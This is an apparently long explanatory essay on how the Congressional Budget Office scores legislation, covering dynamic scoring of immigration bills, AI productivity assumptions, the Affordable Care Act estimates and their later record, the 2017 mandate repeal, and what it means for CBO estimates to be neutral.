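Holtz-Eakin also answers the complaint that CBO ignored the president's tariffs and deregulation. Congress asks CBO to score bills, and those policies weren't in the bill. If the administration had sent Congress a complete budget, CBO would have analyzed the whole plan, including its economic effects.

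### Scoring immigrants who earn nothing

Holding GDP fixed produces its strangest results for bills that would increase immigration. Under the conventional method, analysts implicitly assume that whatever new immigrants earn, other people lose, so tax revenue stays the same. But analysts do count the federal benefits immigrants would receive, such as health insurance subsidies. As a result, essentially any bill that admits more people scores as raising the deficit.

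Suppose a bill admits 10,000 engineers who each pay $35,000 a year in federal taxes and receive $3,000 in benefits. Under conventional scoring, the bill costs $30 million a year. If analysts also count the taxes, it saves $320 million a year.

Real bills show the same reversal. In 2022 CBO estimated that a provision to give more green cards to people with advanced science and engineering degrees would cost $3.1 billion over a decade. For a 2013 bill with a similar aim, it had counted the new workers' taxes and estimated that deficits would fall by $110 billion. The bills differed, so the method doesn't explain the whole gap. To isolate the method's effect, Elmendorf and Williams ran a single proposal through the Penn Wharton Budget Model both ways. The proposal raised deficits slightly over twenty years under the conventional method, but lowered them when the taxes were included, by more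 each year as the new residents became citizens and sponsored relatives.

When CBO scored a broad immigration bill in 2013, it said that assuming no change in total employment would be "highly implausible", so it counted the immigrants' wages and the taxes on them. Elmendorf and colleagues call this population change scoring and know of four bills for which CBO has used it. The method leaves out effects that are harder to estimate, such as how the newcomers would change investment, interest rates and productivity.

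CBO estimated that the surge of immigration that began in 2022, mostly of people with much less education than engineers, would cut federal deficits by $0.9 trillion over a decade, adding $1.2 trillion to revenue and $0.3 trillion to spending. About two-thirds of that reduction came from the change in population alone. But some costs fall outside the federal budget. A 2017 National Academies study found that first-generation immigrants cost state and local governments more than native-born people do, while their children were among the strongest fiscal contributors.

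Whether to admit more immigrants is a value choice, but whether those immigrants would earn money is a factual question that can be answered fairly well. Under the conventional rule, analysts instead use an assumption they know is false, and the resulting error always favors people who want less immigration.

### When a guess is better than zero

Critics of dynamic scoring say that macroeconomic effects are too uncertain to include, but leaving an effect out amounts to estimating it at zero, which may be a worse guess. Elmendorf and colleagues use a small example to show when zero is the worse guess. Suppose an effect on the budget is equally likely to be −1, 0, 1 or 2, so it averages 0.5. Analysts can handle it in four ways.

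| What the analysts do | Their estimates when the truth is −1, 0, 1, 2 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the effect out | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 |
| Get the average right but can't tell cases apart | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Get the average wrong but rank the cases correctly, with cautious estimates | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.6 |
| Get the average and the ranking right, with exaggerated estimates | −3, −1, 2, 4 | 1.6 |

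The typical error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. In the first row, the errors are 1, 0, 1 and 2, so their squares average 1.5 and the typical error is about 1.2. Squaring makes a large mistake count for much more than several small ones, which is why the analysts in the last row do worst even though they understand the situation fairly well. They would have done better to leave the effect out.

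Getting the direction wrong is also worse than leaving the effect out. If analysts in the same example estimated −0.5 every time, their typical error would be 1.5.

Analysts should therefore include an effect when they know its usual direction and can avoid exaggerating it. The taxes paid by skilled immigrants and the broad effects of income tax rates easily meet this test, but other effects don't. When CBO studied three ways to cut food stamps, it couldn't tell without detailed analysis whether some of them would lead people to work more or less. CBO also said it had too little information to estimate how many more energy projects would go ahead under a 2023 bill meant to speed up their permits.

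This also weakens the claim that uncertainty is particular to dynamic estimates. Economists have studied how taxes affect work far more than they have studied many of the responses analysts already include, such as whether service members will pay into an education benefit.

### Time, size and trust

Time is a harder problem, because dynamic estimates take longer to produce and committees keep rewriting their bills in response to each score. If a committee works from conventional figures for weeks before it gets a dynamic score, it may have been rewriting the bill to meet the wrong target. In 2025 the dynamic estimate of the House bill came after the vote. Elmendorf and colleagues suggest that CBO could prepare simple calculators in advance, for example for the revenue from each additional immigrant with a given level of education. This would work for policies measured in dollars or numbers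 of people, but it wouldn't help much with health bills, which can change insurance in many different ways.

Most bills barely affect the economy, which is another objection, but even a small effect can change a bill's score if it is large compared with the bill. The green card provision would have made no visible difference to GDP, but leaving out the immigrants' earnings changed its score from a saving to a cost.

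Lucas worries most about trust. Members of Congress with very different economic views have to accept the same estimates, and she thinks their agreement to do so is fragile. Some believe infrastructure spending pays for itself, while others regard most of it as pork. So far CBO has mostly been able to stay out of that argument, because it estimates costs and leaves politicians to judge the benefits. If it had to estimate the productivity gained from a highway bill, it would be taking a side.

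Elmendorf and colleagues reply that CBO has made its methods more complicated before without losing Congress's confidence, and that leaving out effects everyone expects can also damage trust. The events of 2025 partly support each side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other Republicans rejected the dynamic estimate because they thought it understated growth. But they were already attacking the conventional estimate, and the White House had called the agency partisan, so the dynamic estimate may not have reduced trust in CBO much further.

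Lucas suggests a compromise in which analysts would count a bill's direct effects on work, saving and investment but still hold GDP, productivity, inflation and interest rates fixed. This would correct most of the immigration problem with little extra work, but it would also make tax cuts financed by borrowing look cheaper than they are. For the 2025 act, analysts would count much of the gain from extra work and investment but none of the $405 billion in higher interest costs. Lucas defends leaving interest rates out on the grounds that economists know too little about how federal debt affects them. But economists also know too little about many of the elasticities that analysts already use, and there is little doubt that more debt raises interest rates.

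### Growth from tax cuts and growth from spending

G. William Hoagland, who started at CBO in 1976, complains in another comment on the paper that dynamic scoring has mostly benefited tax bills. He writes that the tax committees of both parties ask JCT for dynamic estimates and will never stop. Spending programs rarely get dynamic estimates, and CBO has never included the economic effects of federal investment in an official score.

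He gives the example of research, which Congress can encourage with a tax credit for companies or with grants to universities. If the tax credit is part of a bill with a dynamic score, the tax committee can use the predicted growth to help pay for other tax cuts. The appropriations committees can't do the same with growth from the grants, partly because of the scorekeeping guidelines that also keep them from counting savings from anti-fraud work. Economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate that federal spending on research outside defense has returned between 140 and 210 percent, far more than forecasters expect from a typical tax cut.

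The size threshold adds to the imbalance. A bill that gave universities an extra $10 billion a year would fall far below the threshold, however much growth it produced, while a large tax bill usually exceeds it. No rule limits dynamic scoring to taxes, but it will mostly apply to them when Congress bundles its tax changes into very large bills.

Elmendorf and colleagues discuss, but do not recommend, the alternative of choosing policy areas, such as research or immigration, and scoring every bill in them dynamically, whether it changes taxes or spending. That would be fairer to competing proposals with the same goal. But somebody would have to pick the areas, and a Congress that wanted tax cuts to look cheap could pick different ones from a Congress that wanted to expand childcare. Politicians of both parties would like credit for growth. During the 2024 campaign, Kamala Harris said that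 investing in a broad-based economy "pays for itself", and Donald Trump said that growth would pay for extending his tax cuts.

### How much growth to expect from AI

Analysts build some assumptions about growth into the baseline, so those assumptions affect every score. In February 2026 CBO assumed that wider use of generative AI would raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year through 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026). After a decade the economy would be about 1 percent larger than it would be without AI. Total growth would still average only 1.8 percent a year, partly because lower immigration would slow workforce growth.

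The evidence since then doesn't settle whether 0.1 is too low. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (July 2026) notes that labor productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. If AI accounted for half of that increase in growth and the gain lasted, CBO's figure would be about five times too small. But economists at the Federal Reserve found that AI's effect on total productivity was still small and that the recent improvement probably came from earlier causes. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that most firms don't use AI intensively, or at all, which explains why the effect has been small so far but leaves a great deal of room for it to grow.

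Much faster growth would substantially improve the budget. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reports an estimate of how much AI could reduce deficits, along with reasons the savings might not last, such as longer lives and a possible AI arms race. CBO's director told an interviewer in October that growth would have to reach 5 to 6 percent to stabilize the debt on its own, which he called "probably not plausible" (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). The economy grew 2.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026 (San Francisco Fed, 2026, *FedViews*).

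CBO can change its assumption about AI in any new forecast, but bills that would speed up or slow down the use of AI are harder to handle. Suppose Congress considered a law that restricted how companies could use AI and cost the government almost nothing to enforce. A conventional estimate would show almost no budgetary effect, because analysts would hold GDP fixed. The House rule wouldn't require them to account for changes in GDP unless a congressional leader designated the bill as major, even if the bill would change growth by more than the 2025 tax cuts did.

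## The Affordable Care Act estimates: the choices in one case

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 (ACA) aimed to insure most Americans who had no health insurance. It expanded Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, and created exchanges where people without coverage through work could buy subsidized private plans. It also required nearly everyone to have insurance or pay a penalty, a rule known as the individual mandate. To score the law, CBO and JCT had to make almost every kind of choice described so far and predict how about 270 million people, their employers and 50 states would respond. One of the choices that shaped the law dated from 1994.

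### Are compulsory premiums federal money?

President Clinton's health plan would have guaranteed insurance to everyone, with employers paying much of the cost. Most premiums would have gone to health alliances, regional purchasing bodies that the states would set up, and then to private insurers, without passing through the Treasury.

In *An Analysis of the Administration's Health Proposal* (February 1994), CBO had to decide whether the premiums the proposal required were federal money. The precedents conflicted. The federal budget includes two privately managed health funds for retired coal miners, because federal law requires companies to pay into them and determines how the money is used. But it leaves out 17 boards that promote farm products such as milk and cut flowers, although federal law makes producers pay for those too. It also leaves out what businesses spend to comply with the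 minimum wage.

CBO concluded that the premiums were federal receipts. Federal law would guarantee the benefits, limit the premiums and compel people to pay, so the alliances would mostly act as agents of the government. CBO also worried that if the alliances were left out of the federal budget, Congress could cut what it paid them for Medicaid patients, let other people's premiums rise to cover the difference, and report a saving.

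Counting the alliances made the government look much larger but left the deficit unchanged, as CBO's projections for fiscal year 2004 show.

| | No plan | Plan, without the alliances | Plan, with the alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal spending | $2,419 billion | $2,472 billion | $2,985 billion |
| Federal receipts | $2,054 billion | $2,107 billion | $2,620 billion |
| Deficit | $365 billion | $365 billion | $365 billion |

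CBO called the classification a matter of judgment, described its own role as "strictly advisory", and urged Congress to settle the question in law. Opponents still used the decision against the plan.

The deficit estimate itself was less damaging than it sounded. The administration expected the plan to reduce deficits by about $60 billion from 1995 through 2000, while CBO expected it to increase them by more than $70 billion. Much of the gap came from subsidies to employers, because CBO expected higher premiums and thought low-wage workers would cluster in the subsidized firms. CBO also said the difference was small compared with the uncertainty, and that the plan might reduce deficits in the long term.

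Other bills that year dropped the alliances and required people to buy private insurance. In August, CBO's *The Budgetary Treatment of an Individual Mandate to Buy Health Insurance* (1994) considered whether those premiums belonged in the budget too. It noted that the government had never required people to buy anything as a condition of living lawfully in the United States.

The memo's best argument for counting the premiums was that otherwise Congress could control almost any private spending, even telling every family what to buy, without the budget showing it. The argument against counting them was that the money would go straight from customers to private companies, and the budget already left out what firms spend to obey regulations. The memo found "no self-evident way" to decide and again left the question to Congress. None of the bills passed, so Congress never had to answer it.

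### How the 2009 drafters avoided the precedent

Democrats remembered all this when they returned to health care in 2009. *When Do Regulations Turn Private Insurance into Government Insurance?* (Marron 2009) describes how congressional leaders asked CBO early on when it would treat private insurance premiums as part of the federal budget. CBO published its test in May. Premiums would count as federal if a bill made insurance a governmental program, tightly controlled by the federal government and with little choice for buyers and sellers, but not if private companies kept significant flexibility over the types and prices of their plans.

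Lawmakers wrote the 2009 bills to pass this test. The bills required people to have insurance and set rules on whom insurers had to accept, but CBO found enough choice left to treat the market as private. It therefore counted the subsidies and the Medicaid expansion, but not the premiums that people and employers paid.

In December, Senate Democrats considered a rule that came close to the line. It would have required insurers to spend at least 90 percent of premiums on health care and refund any shortfall to customers. The share spent on care is called the medical loss ratio. An insurer that collected $100 million and spent $82 million on care would owe its customers $8 million.

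On December 13, CBO warned in *Budgetary Treatment of Proposals to Regulate Medical Loss Ratios* that a 90 percent minimum medical loss ratio, on top of the rest of the bill, would make private insurance "an essentially governmental program," with all its premiums counted in the federal budget. CBO reasoned that a rule affecting most insurers would force many of them to change how they operated or leave the market, which would reduce choice. It would not object to a minimum of 80 percent for individuals and small employers, or 85 percent for large ones. It conceded that a precise threshold was hard to set because the ratios fall along a continuum.

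*How Has The Bill Changed?* (Appel, 2009) reports that the Senate's next version set the minimums at exactly 80 and 85 percent. With an 80 percent minimum, the insurer in the example owes its customers nothing. CBO hadn't recommended those numbers, and senators were free to ignore them. But doing so would have meant a score that counted hundreds of billions of dollars of private premiums in the federal budget, so CBO's estimate of where most insurers stood became the limit on what insurers could keep.

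According to the blog Firedoglake, Michael Cannon of the libertarian Cato Institute called the memo a "smoking gun". He argued that Democrats had hidden more than half the cost of their bills. He was right that they had designed the bills to keep compulsory premiums out of the score. But people and employers would have paid most of those premiums anyway, and including them would have raised spending and receipts equally. CBO also disclosed the burden, telling Congress that the bill's mandates would cost private firms and individuals far more than $141 million a year, the threshold at which it must report such costs.

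### The March 2010 score

The Senate passed its bill in December 2009. Democrats then wrote a second bill to amend it and passed that one through reconciliation. CBO (2010) scored the two together in its final estimate of March 20.

| Item | Effect on deficits, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|
| Medicaid and children's health insurance | Up $434 billion |
| Exchange subsidies and related spending | Up $464 billion |
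| Tax credits for small employers | Up $40 billion |
| **Gross cost of coverage** | **Up $938 billion** |
| Penalties on individuals and employers | Down $69 billion |
| Tax on expensive insurance plans | Down $32 billion |
| Other effects of wider coverage, mostly on taxes | Down $48 billion |
| **Net cost of coverage** | **Up $788 billion** |
| Other spending changes, mostly lower Medicare payments | Down $511 billion |
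| Other taxes and fees | Down $420 billion |
| **Total** | **Down $143 billion** |

The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding. Gross and net cost are both legitimate measures of what the coverage cost, and people later badly confused the two.

Of the $143 billion, $19 billion came from student loan changes unrelated to health. The second bill also ended a program that guaranteed private student loans and replaced it with direct government lending. The health and tax provisions alone reduced deficits by $124 billion.

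CBO and JCT expected 32 million fewer people under 65 to be uninsured by 2019, leaving 23 million without coverage. About 8 million would use the exchanges in 2014, 21 million in 2016 and 24 million by 2019. Medicaid and children's insurance would gain another 16 million.

The same letter estimated that the legislation would increase the "federal budgetary commitment to health care" by about $390 billion over the decade, a figure that opponents could use. CBO calculates this commitment by adding up federal health spending and tax breaks for health care. The law could lower the deficit and still expand the government's role in health care because much of the money to pay for it came from taxes unrelated to health care.

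### Ten years of revenue and six years of benefits

Critics said the saving was an illusion of timing, because the taxes and Medicare cuts began early while the main benefits did not start until 2014. They were right about the timing, as coverage would cost only $29 billion from 2010 through 2013 and $758 billion in the next six years. The late start held down the headline cost, as delayed benefits did in earlier examples.

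The delayed start of benefits explains only part of the saving. In CBO's yearly figures, the law reduces deficits by $59 billion in the first four years and by another $84 billion in the six years when benefits are paid. Most of the $84 billion comes in 2014 and 2015, while enrollment is still growing. From 2016 through 2019 the law reduces deficits by only $13 billion in total, which is close to breaking even. CBO expected the savings to grow in the following decade to somewhere around half a percent of GDP.

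### Paying the doctors

In March 2010, Medicare's payments to doctors were due to fall by about 21 percent, and then by about 2 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Congress had repeatedly postponed such cuts. Paul Ryan, the senior Republican on the House Budget Committee, asked what would happen if Congress passed the health legislation along with a separate bill to raise doctors' pay.

CBO (2010) replied that the three bills together would add $59 billion to deficits. The health legislation on its own would save $138 billion, according to the preliminary estimate in use that week. The doctors' bill would cost $208 billion on its own, but about $10 billion less if enacted with the health legislation, mainly because that legislation changed how Medicare pays private plans.

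Ryan's question showed that the budget as a whole was in worse shape than the score suggested, but not that the ACA cost more, because Congress would have faced the same cost of paying doctors if the ACA had failed. The $208 billion counted as new spending because the baseline assumed cuts to doctors' pay that few people expected to happen. His point is stronger as a complaint about priorities, since Congress was using up Medicare savings that it could have spent on doctors.

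### Early premiums for long-term care

The ACA also created a voluntary long-term care insurance program called CLASS. Members would pay premiums for at least five years before they could claim benefits, so the program would collect far more than it paid out in its first decade. CBO estimated that it would reduce deficits by $70 billion, almost half of the law's total estimated deficit reduction.

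This was mostly an effect of the budget window, since premiums would be collected within it and many of the benefits paid later. The Obama administration abandoned CLASS in 2011 because it couldn't find a way to make the program support itself, and Congress repealed it in early 2013. Without CLASS and the student loan changes, the score would have shown a ten-year saving of $54 billion, which is less than 6 percent of the gross cost of coverage over the same period. A modest error elsewhere in the estimate could erase it.

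The score also left out spending that Congress would have to appropriate later. CBO expected the IRS and the health department each to need at least $5 billion over ten years to run parts of the law, and it found at least $50 billion in grants and other programs that the law authorized but did not fund. The usual conventions keep such spending out of the total, and CBO pointed out the omission in the letter.

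### One set of Medicare savings with two uses

Supporters said the law would both pay for new coverage and extend the life of Medicare's hospital trust fund. CBO projected that the fund would run out of money in 2017 without the law and would have a balance of about $219 billion at the end of 2019 with it.

Ryan asked for the score without the trust fund. The law would improve the fund's finances by $398 billion, through $286 billion in lower payments and $112 billion in higher payroll taxes. It would increase deficits in the rest of the budget by $260 billion, which leaves the $138 billion saving.

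CBO said that most of the trust fund's gains would pay for other spending and "would not enhance" the government's ability to pay for future Medicare benefits. Similarly, a household that cuts its grocery bill by $398 and spends $260 of that on something else has only $138 left to save, even if it records the full $398 as grocery savings.

The score itself counted each dollar once, so this criticism applies to speeches that claimed both uses in full.

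### The savings that depended on later Congresses

In hindsight, Ryan's most useful question was how the law would affect deficits in the decade after 2019 if Congress made four changes: never imposing the tax on expensive insurance plans, letting exchange subsidies keep growing at their earlier pace, paying doctors more, and never using a new board meant to restrain Medicare spending. CBO said the law would then increase deficits by around a quarter of a percent of GDP instead of reducing them by around half a percent.

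Congress later did three of the four. It replaced the doctors' payment formula in 2015, repealed the Medicare board in 2018 before it had any members, and repealed the tax on expensive plans in 2019 before anybody paid it. CBO had warned in its main estimate that the law relied on policies that "might be difficult to sustain over a long period of time." A score has to assume that Congress will keep those policies, and Ryan's alternative helped readers see how much depended on that assumption.

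### Forecasts and outcomes

Nobody can check the $143 billion estimate because, as CBO explained in a later review of its forecasts, the law's Medicare savings and tax changes are mixed into spending and revenue that would have existed anyway. The review covered what people could count, mainly insurance coverage, exchange subsidies and the cost of newly eligible Medicaid members.

| | 2010 forecast | 2013 forecast | Outcome |
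|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people under 65 with insurance in 2016 | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subsidies and new Medicaid spending, 2014–2015 | 14% too high | 14% too low | |
| Subsidies and new Medicaid spending, 2016 | 43% too high | 29% too high | |

In 2013, before the main provisions took effect, 83 percent of people had insurance. CBO forecast that the law would raise this to 92 percent, and it rose to 90 percent, so the law achieved most of the predicted gain. But CBO was much less accurate about how people would get their coverage, which determined what the government paid.

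*The CBO's Crystal Ball* (Glied, Arora and Solis-Roman, 2015) found that CBO overestimated exchange enrollment by 30 percent and exchange costs by 28 percent, and underestimated Medicaid enrollment by about 14 percent. *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026), a critical review by OpenTheBooks, a group that tracks government spending, reports that for most of the past decade the exchanges had only about half the enrollment CBO had projected.

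CBO attributes most of its errors to the economy and to how people and employers responded to the law. It had expected 8 to 9 million people to lose an employer's offer of insurance, many of them low-wage workers who could get subsidies on the exchanges. Fewer people need coverage through the exchanges when employers keep their plans.

CBO's 2010 forecast assumed that every state would expand Medicaid, because the law effectively required it. In 2012 the Supreme Court made the expansion optional, and CBO cut the projected net cost of coverage over 11 years from $1,252 billion to $1,168 billion in *Updated Estimates for the Coverage Provisions of the Affordable Care Act* (2012). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP) calculates that, after adjusting for the states that didn't expand, the drop in the uninsured rate was almost 90 percent of what CBO had predicted. The adjustment is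 fair, since CBO could hardly have scored a court ruling two years in advance.

How accurate CBO looks also depends on which forecast is checked. A fact check by the television station WBIR compared a projected uninsured rate of 11 percent in 2016 with an actual rate of 10.3 percent, which makes CBO look slightly pessimistic. The 11 percent matches the 2013 forecast. In 2010, CBO had projected 7.6 percent, which was optimistic. The 2013 forecast is the better test of how well analysts understood insurance markets, because by then they knew about the Court's ruling, but Congress had the 2010 forecast when it voted.

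Other forecasters did no better than CBO. In its review, CBO compared its 2010 estimates with those of Medicare's actuaries, the RAND Corporation and the consulting firm Lewin. CBO's estimates for 2014 and 2015 were much closer to the outcome than the others, and its estimate for 2016 was about as high as their average.

Over a longer period the two large errors partly canceled out. OpenTheBooks reports that exchange subsidies and a related state program cost $694 billion from 2014 to 2024, compared with nearly $1 trillion in CBO's 2014 projection. The Medicaid expansion cost $873 billion, compared with a projected $802 billion. Together they cost about 13 percent less than CBO expected. Some of the extra Medicaid cost came from the pandemic, when Congress paid states more and told them not to remove people from the program. The forecast looks fairly good if judged only by the total but terrible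 if judged only by the exchanges.

### The "trillion-dollar miss"

OpenTheBooks also accuses CBO of a "trillion-dollar miss" on the ACA. It compares the 2010 estimate of $788 billion with a 2012 estimate of $1.76 trillion and concludes that the cost rose by $972 billion, or 123 percent. Both estimates are real, but they measure different things.

The $788 billion is a net cost, after subtracting penalties and related revenue, while the $1.76 trillion is a gross cost. In its March 2012 update, CBO put the gross cost at $1,762 billion and the net cost at $1,252 billion.

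| | 2010 estimate | 2012 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years counted | 2010–2019 | 2012–2022 |
| Years with the main benefits in force | 6 | 9 |
| Gross cost of coverage | $938 billion | $1,762 billion |
| Net cost of coverage | $788 billion | $1,252 billion |

Comparing the two net estimates reduces the gap from $974 billion to $464 billion. The remaining gap exists because the later window drops 2010 and 2011, when the law spent almost nothing on coverage, and adds 2020 through 2022, when it would be fully in effect. OpenTheBooks mentions the extra three years but still presents the whole difference as CBO's error.

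The 2010 estimate can be extended to cover the same years. It put the net cost at about $777 billion from 2012 through 2019, including $172 billion in 2019. If the cost had stayed at $172 billion a year through 2022, the total for 2012 to 2022 would have been about $1.29 trillion. The cost would have grown, so the true equivalent is higher. CBO's 2012 figure of $1.25 trillion was therefore a little lower than its 2010 estimate implied.

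CRFB's *Fiscal Fact Checker* also found at the time that the cost had stayed roughly the same over comparable years. CBO (2012) replied to commentators who said its estimates had changed significantly: "That's not our perspective." The claim has still persisted for 14 years, probably because both of its numbers come from CBO documents. The late start of the benefits made the law look cheaper in 2010 and made its cost appear to have jumped in 2012.

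### The 2017 repeal bills

Republicans tried to repeal much of the ACA in 2017. In March, CBO estimated that the House bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years and leave 24 million more people uninsured in 2026. The House amended the bill and passed it on May 4 without waiting for a new score. Almost three weeks later, CBO estimated that the amended bill would reduce deficits by $119 billion and leave 23 million more people uninsured.

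The coverage numbers dominated the debate. Health Secretary Tom Price said CBO had been wrong about the ACA and was wrong again, and Senator John Cornyn called its estimates "fake news", according to CBPP. The repeal failed in the Senate in July.

A large part of both the coverage loss and the saving depended on one assumption about how strongly the mandate made people get insurance. In the March score, CBO expected 14 million more people to be uninsured in 2018, mostly because the penalty would end. Some would drop insurance they had bought only to avoid the penalty, and others would stop looking for coverage, including Medicaid. The assumption mattered less for later years. CBO expected Medicaid to have 14 million fewer members by 2026, partly because the bill would cut its federal funding.

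The government saves money when people go without subsidized insurance, so the more CBO assumes the mandate increases enrollment, the larger the coverage losses and savings it estimates from repeal. In November 2017, CBO estimated that ending the mandate alone would leave 13 million more people uninsured by 2027 and save $338 billion over ten years. In an unusual warning, it added that its analysts were revising their method and that early results suggested both effects would probably be smaller. Because the revision wasn't finished, CBO published estimates based on the old method.

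Republicans put the repeal of the penalty in their tax bill a few weeks later, and JCT staff estimated that it would save $314 billion. Without those savings, the bill would have cost about $1,770 billion, over its limit of $1,500 billion.

In 2018 CBO finished its revision and reduced the estimated effect on coverage by about a third. If the savings had shrunk in proportion, the tax bill would have cost about $1,560 billion, and Republicans would have had to find roughly $60 billion elsewhere. They probably could have done so, but the example shows how much the bill's estimated cost depended on one behavioral assumption.

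NTU's *New Report Reveals How Wrong CBO Was about the Individual Mandate*, from a group that campaigns for lower taxes, argues that the bad estimate helped to halt the repeal of the ACA. This is plausible because the projected coverage losses were the strongest argument against the House bill. But the same overestimate helped Republicans pass their tax cuts five months later. An analyst trying to protect the ACA would have assumed that the mandate had a strong effect in July and a weak one in December.

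The penalty fell to zero in 2019. CBO's November 2017 estimate had implied about 4 million more uninsured people that year. The Census Bureau counted 29.6 million uninsured in 2019, up from 28.6 million in 2018, and exchange sign-ups fell only from about 11.8 million to 11.4 million. These figures suggest that the penalty mattered less than CBO had assumed. They don't measure its effect exactly, because unemployment was very low and more people might have been insured in 2019 with the penalty in place.

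In 2010 analysts had little evidence, since only Massachusetts had tried a similar mandate. They had to assume something, and assuming the mandate had no effect would have been a worse guess. Using the old figure in late 2017 is harder to defend, because they already suspected it was too high. But switching to a new method mid-debate, before anybody had checked it, would have exposed them to accusations of favoring one side. It was reasonable to keep the old method and disclose the likely direction of the error, but only the number counted under the budget rules.

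### The premium credits that expired

In 2021 Congress made the exchange subsidies, which are tax credits, much more generous, and it later extended the larger credits through 2025. Many more people could get a plan without paying a premium, and sign-ups doubled from about 12 million for 2021 to about 24 million for 2025.

Because the larger credits had an end date, CBO's baseline assumed they would lapse. In September 2025 it estimated that making them permanent would add $350 billion to deficits over ten years and increase the number of people with insurance by 3.8 million in 2035. It had projected that letting them expire would leave 2.2 million more people uninsured in 2026, with larger coverage losses in later years.

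If the Senate Budget chairman had counted the premium credits as current policy in June 2025, as he did the expiring tax cuts, extending the credits would have scored at zero.

People can agree on a score and still describe the cost very differently. Spread evenly over ten years, $350 billion is $35 billion a year. That is about $9,200 a year for each of the 3.8 million people who would otherwise go uninsured, or about $1,600 for each of the roughly 22 million people who were receiving credits in 2025. Opponents prefer the $9,200 figure because most of the money would go to people who would have bought insurance anyway. Supporters prefer the $1,600 figure because lower premiums help those people too. Both figures can be calculated from CBO's estimate, but nothing in the estimate shows which group the policy is for.

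The two sides also disagreed about how many enrollees needed their coverage. Representative Andrew Clyde, a Republican, told CBO that about 35 percent of exchange enrollees in 2024 had made no insurance claims, and called many of them "phantoms". In its written reply, CBO said that people who have effectively left the market probably do raise the deficit, because the government pays for their credits. But insurers also lower premiums for everyone else when fewer people make claims. CBO hadn't estimated the size of either effect.

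CBO put the number of people with both an exchange plan and Medicaid at the equivalent of 1.6 million full-year enrollees in 2024, up from 300,000 in 2019. It attributed the overlap to free plans, which gave people no reason to cancel and let some brokers enroll people without their knowledge, and to a pause in the checks that would have caught it. The checks resumed in full in the summer of 2025, and CBO expected the overlap to fall significantly in 2026.

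The larger credits expired on schedule. About 23 million people signed up for 2026, roughly a million fewer than the year before, a much smaller drop than many had feared. But the government counts people as signed up before they have paid a premium, including those whose plans renewed automatically, and some of them would have dropped out when the first higher bill arrived.

Even an accurate count of paying customers would be an imperfect test of CBO's forecast, because enrollment can fall without anyone becoming uninsured, as when someone with Medicaid loses a duplicate exchange plan. The forecast of 2.2 million is for people with no insurance, so a survey of who has coverage is a better test. The comparison gets harder from 2027, when the 2025 tax law will end credits for several groups of lawfully present immigrants. CBO expects that change to reduce exchange enrollment by an average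 of 800,000 a year through 2034.

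## Judging whether an estimate was neutral

CBO's overestimate of the individual mandate's effect hurt Republicans in July 2017 and helped them in December. Whether an estimate helps a party is therefore poor evidence of what the analysts intended. People who call CBO neutral, or deny that it is, could mean any of four things:

- Analysts apply the same rules to every bill.
- Their errors fall equally on both sides.
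- The rules don't push Congress toward one kind of policy.
- Analysts disclose their assumptions well enough for a reader to change them.

An agency can meet some of these standards and fail others. If analysts ignored the benefits of every program, they would treat all bills alike but still push Congress toward spending less.

### The same rules for every bill

CBO comes closest to meeting this standard, because its analysts follow the rules even when the result looks odd. In 2022 they asked the Budget Committees how to project money from the previous year's infrastructure law. As usual, they then extended the latest yearly amount, adjusted for inflation, which raised projected spending through 2032 by $839 billion. CBO warned readers at the time that the baseline contained much more spending than the law had provided, as it told House members in January 2026.

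But the rules treat bills alike only within a category. The baseline assumes that many expiring programs continue and that most expiring tax cuts end. In January 2025, required departures from current law added $3.1 trillion to projected deficits for 2026 through 2035. Continuing expiring programs added $1.8 trillion, and paying Social Security benefits and highway bills in full after their trust funds run out added $1.7 trillion. Continuing certain excise taxes reduced deficits by $0.4 trillion. Whether the rules treat bills alike overall depends on whether expiring tax cuts and expiring programs belong in the same category, which senators disputed in 2025.

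CBO also doesn't give every member of Congress the same service. By law, it works first for the committees that handle the budget, spending and taxes, and it helps individual members as time allows. Representative Glenn Grothman complained that when a committee meets to amend a bill, some of its members may not have seen the informal estimates CBO gave the bill's drafters. CBO replied that it would need more time and staff to make such preliminary work fit to publish.

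### How far off the forecasts have been

Every year CBO compares its projections with what the government actually spent and collected, after adjusting for laws that Congress passed in between. CBO (2023) defines "centeredness" as the opposite of statistical bias, meaning that the errors don't tend to go in one direction. The table combines CBO's findings for the four most recent years it has reviewed. CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* covers 2022, a CBO summary covers 2023, CBO (2025) covers 2024 and CBO (2026) covers 2025.

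| Fiscal year | Revenue forecast | Spending forecast | Deficit forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% too low | 5% too low | Too high by 0.8% of GDP |
| 2023 | 11% too high | 9% too low | Too low by 3.9% of GDP |
| 2024 | 1% too low | 6% too low | Too low by 1.1% of GDP |
| 2025 | 6% too low | 2% too low | Too high by 0.7% of GDP |

The 2023 miss came to more than $1 trillion. Brady reports in *Strengthening the Congressional Budget Office Will Improve Cost Estimates* that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told the House Budget Committee that the causes included executive actions on student debt, the cost of bank failures, and CBO's own mistakes about inflation and interest rates.

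More than half of the 2025 error came from tariffs that the president raised after the forecast, a kind of change CBO doesn't try to predict. Customs duties brought in $195 billion, compared with the $76 billion CBO had projected. Without that difference, the deficit error shrinks from $214 billion to $95 billion.

Over these four years CBO underestimated spending every year and revenue in three of them. These errors fit the complaint that CBO understates both what government costs and what it collects, but prices also rose unusually fast in this period, and inflation raises both spending and revenue. Since 1983, however, CBO has overestimated revenue about as often as it has underestimated it, with an average overestimate of 1.2 percent for the coming fiscal year and 5.6 percent for the sixth year of a projection.

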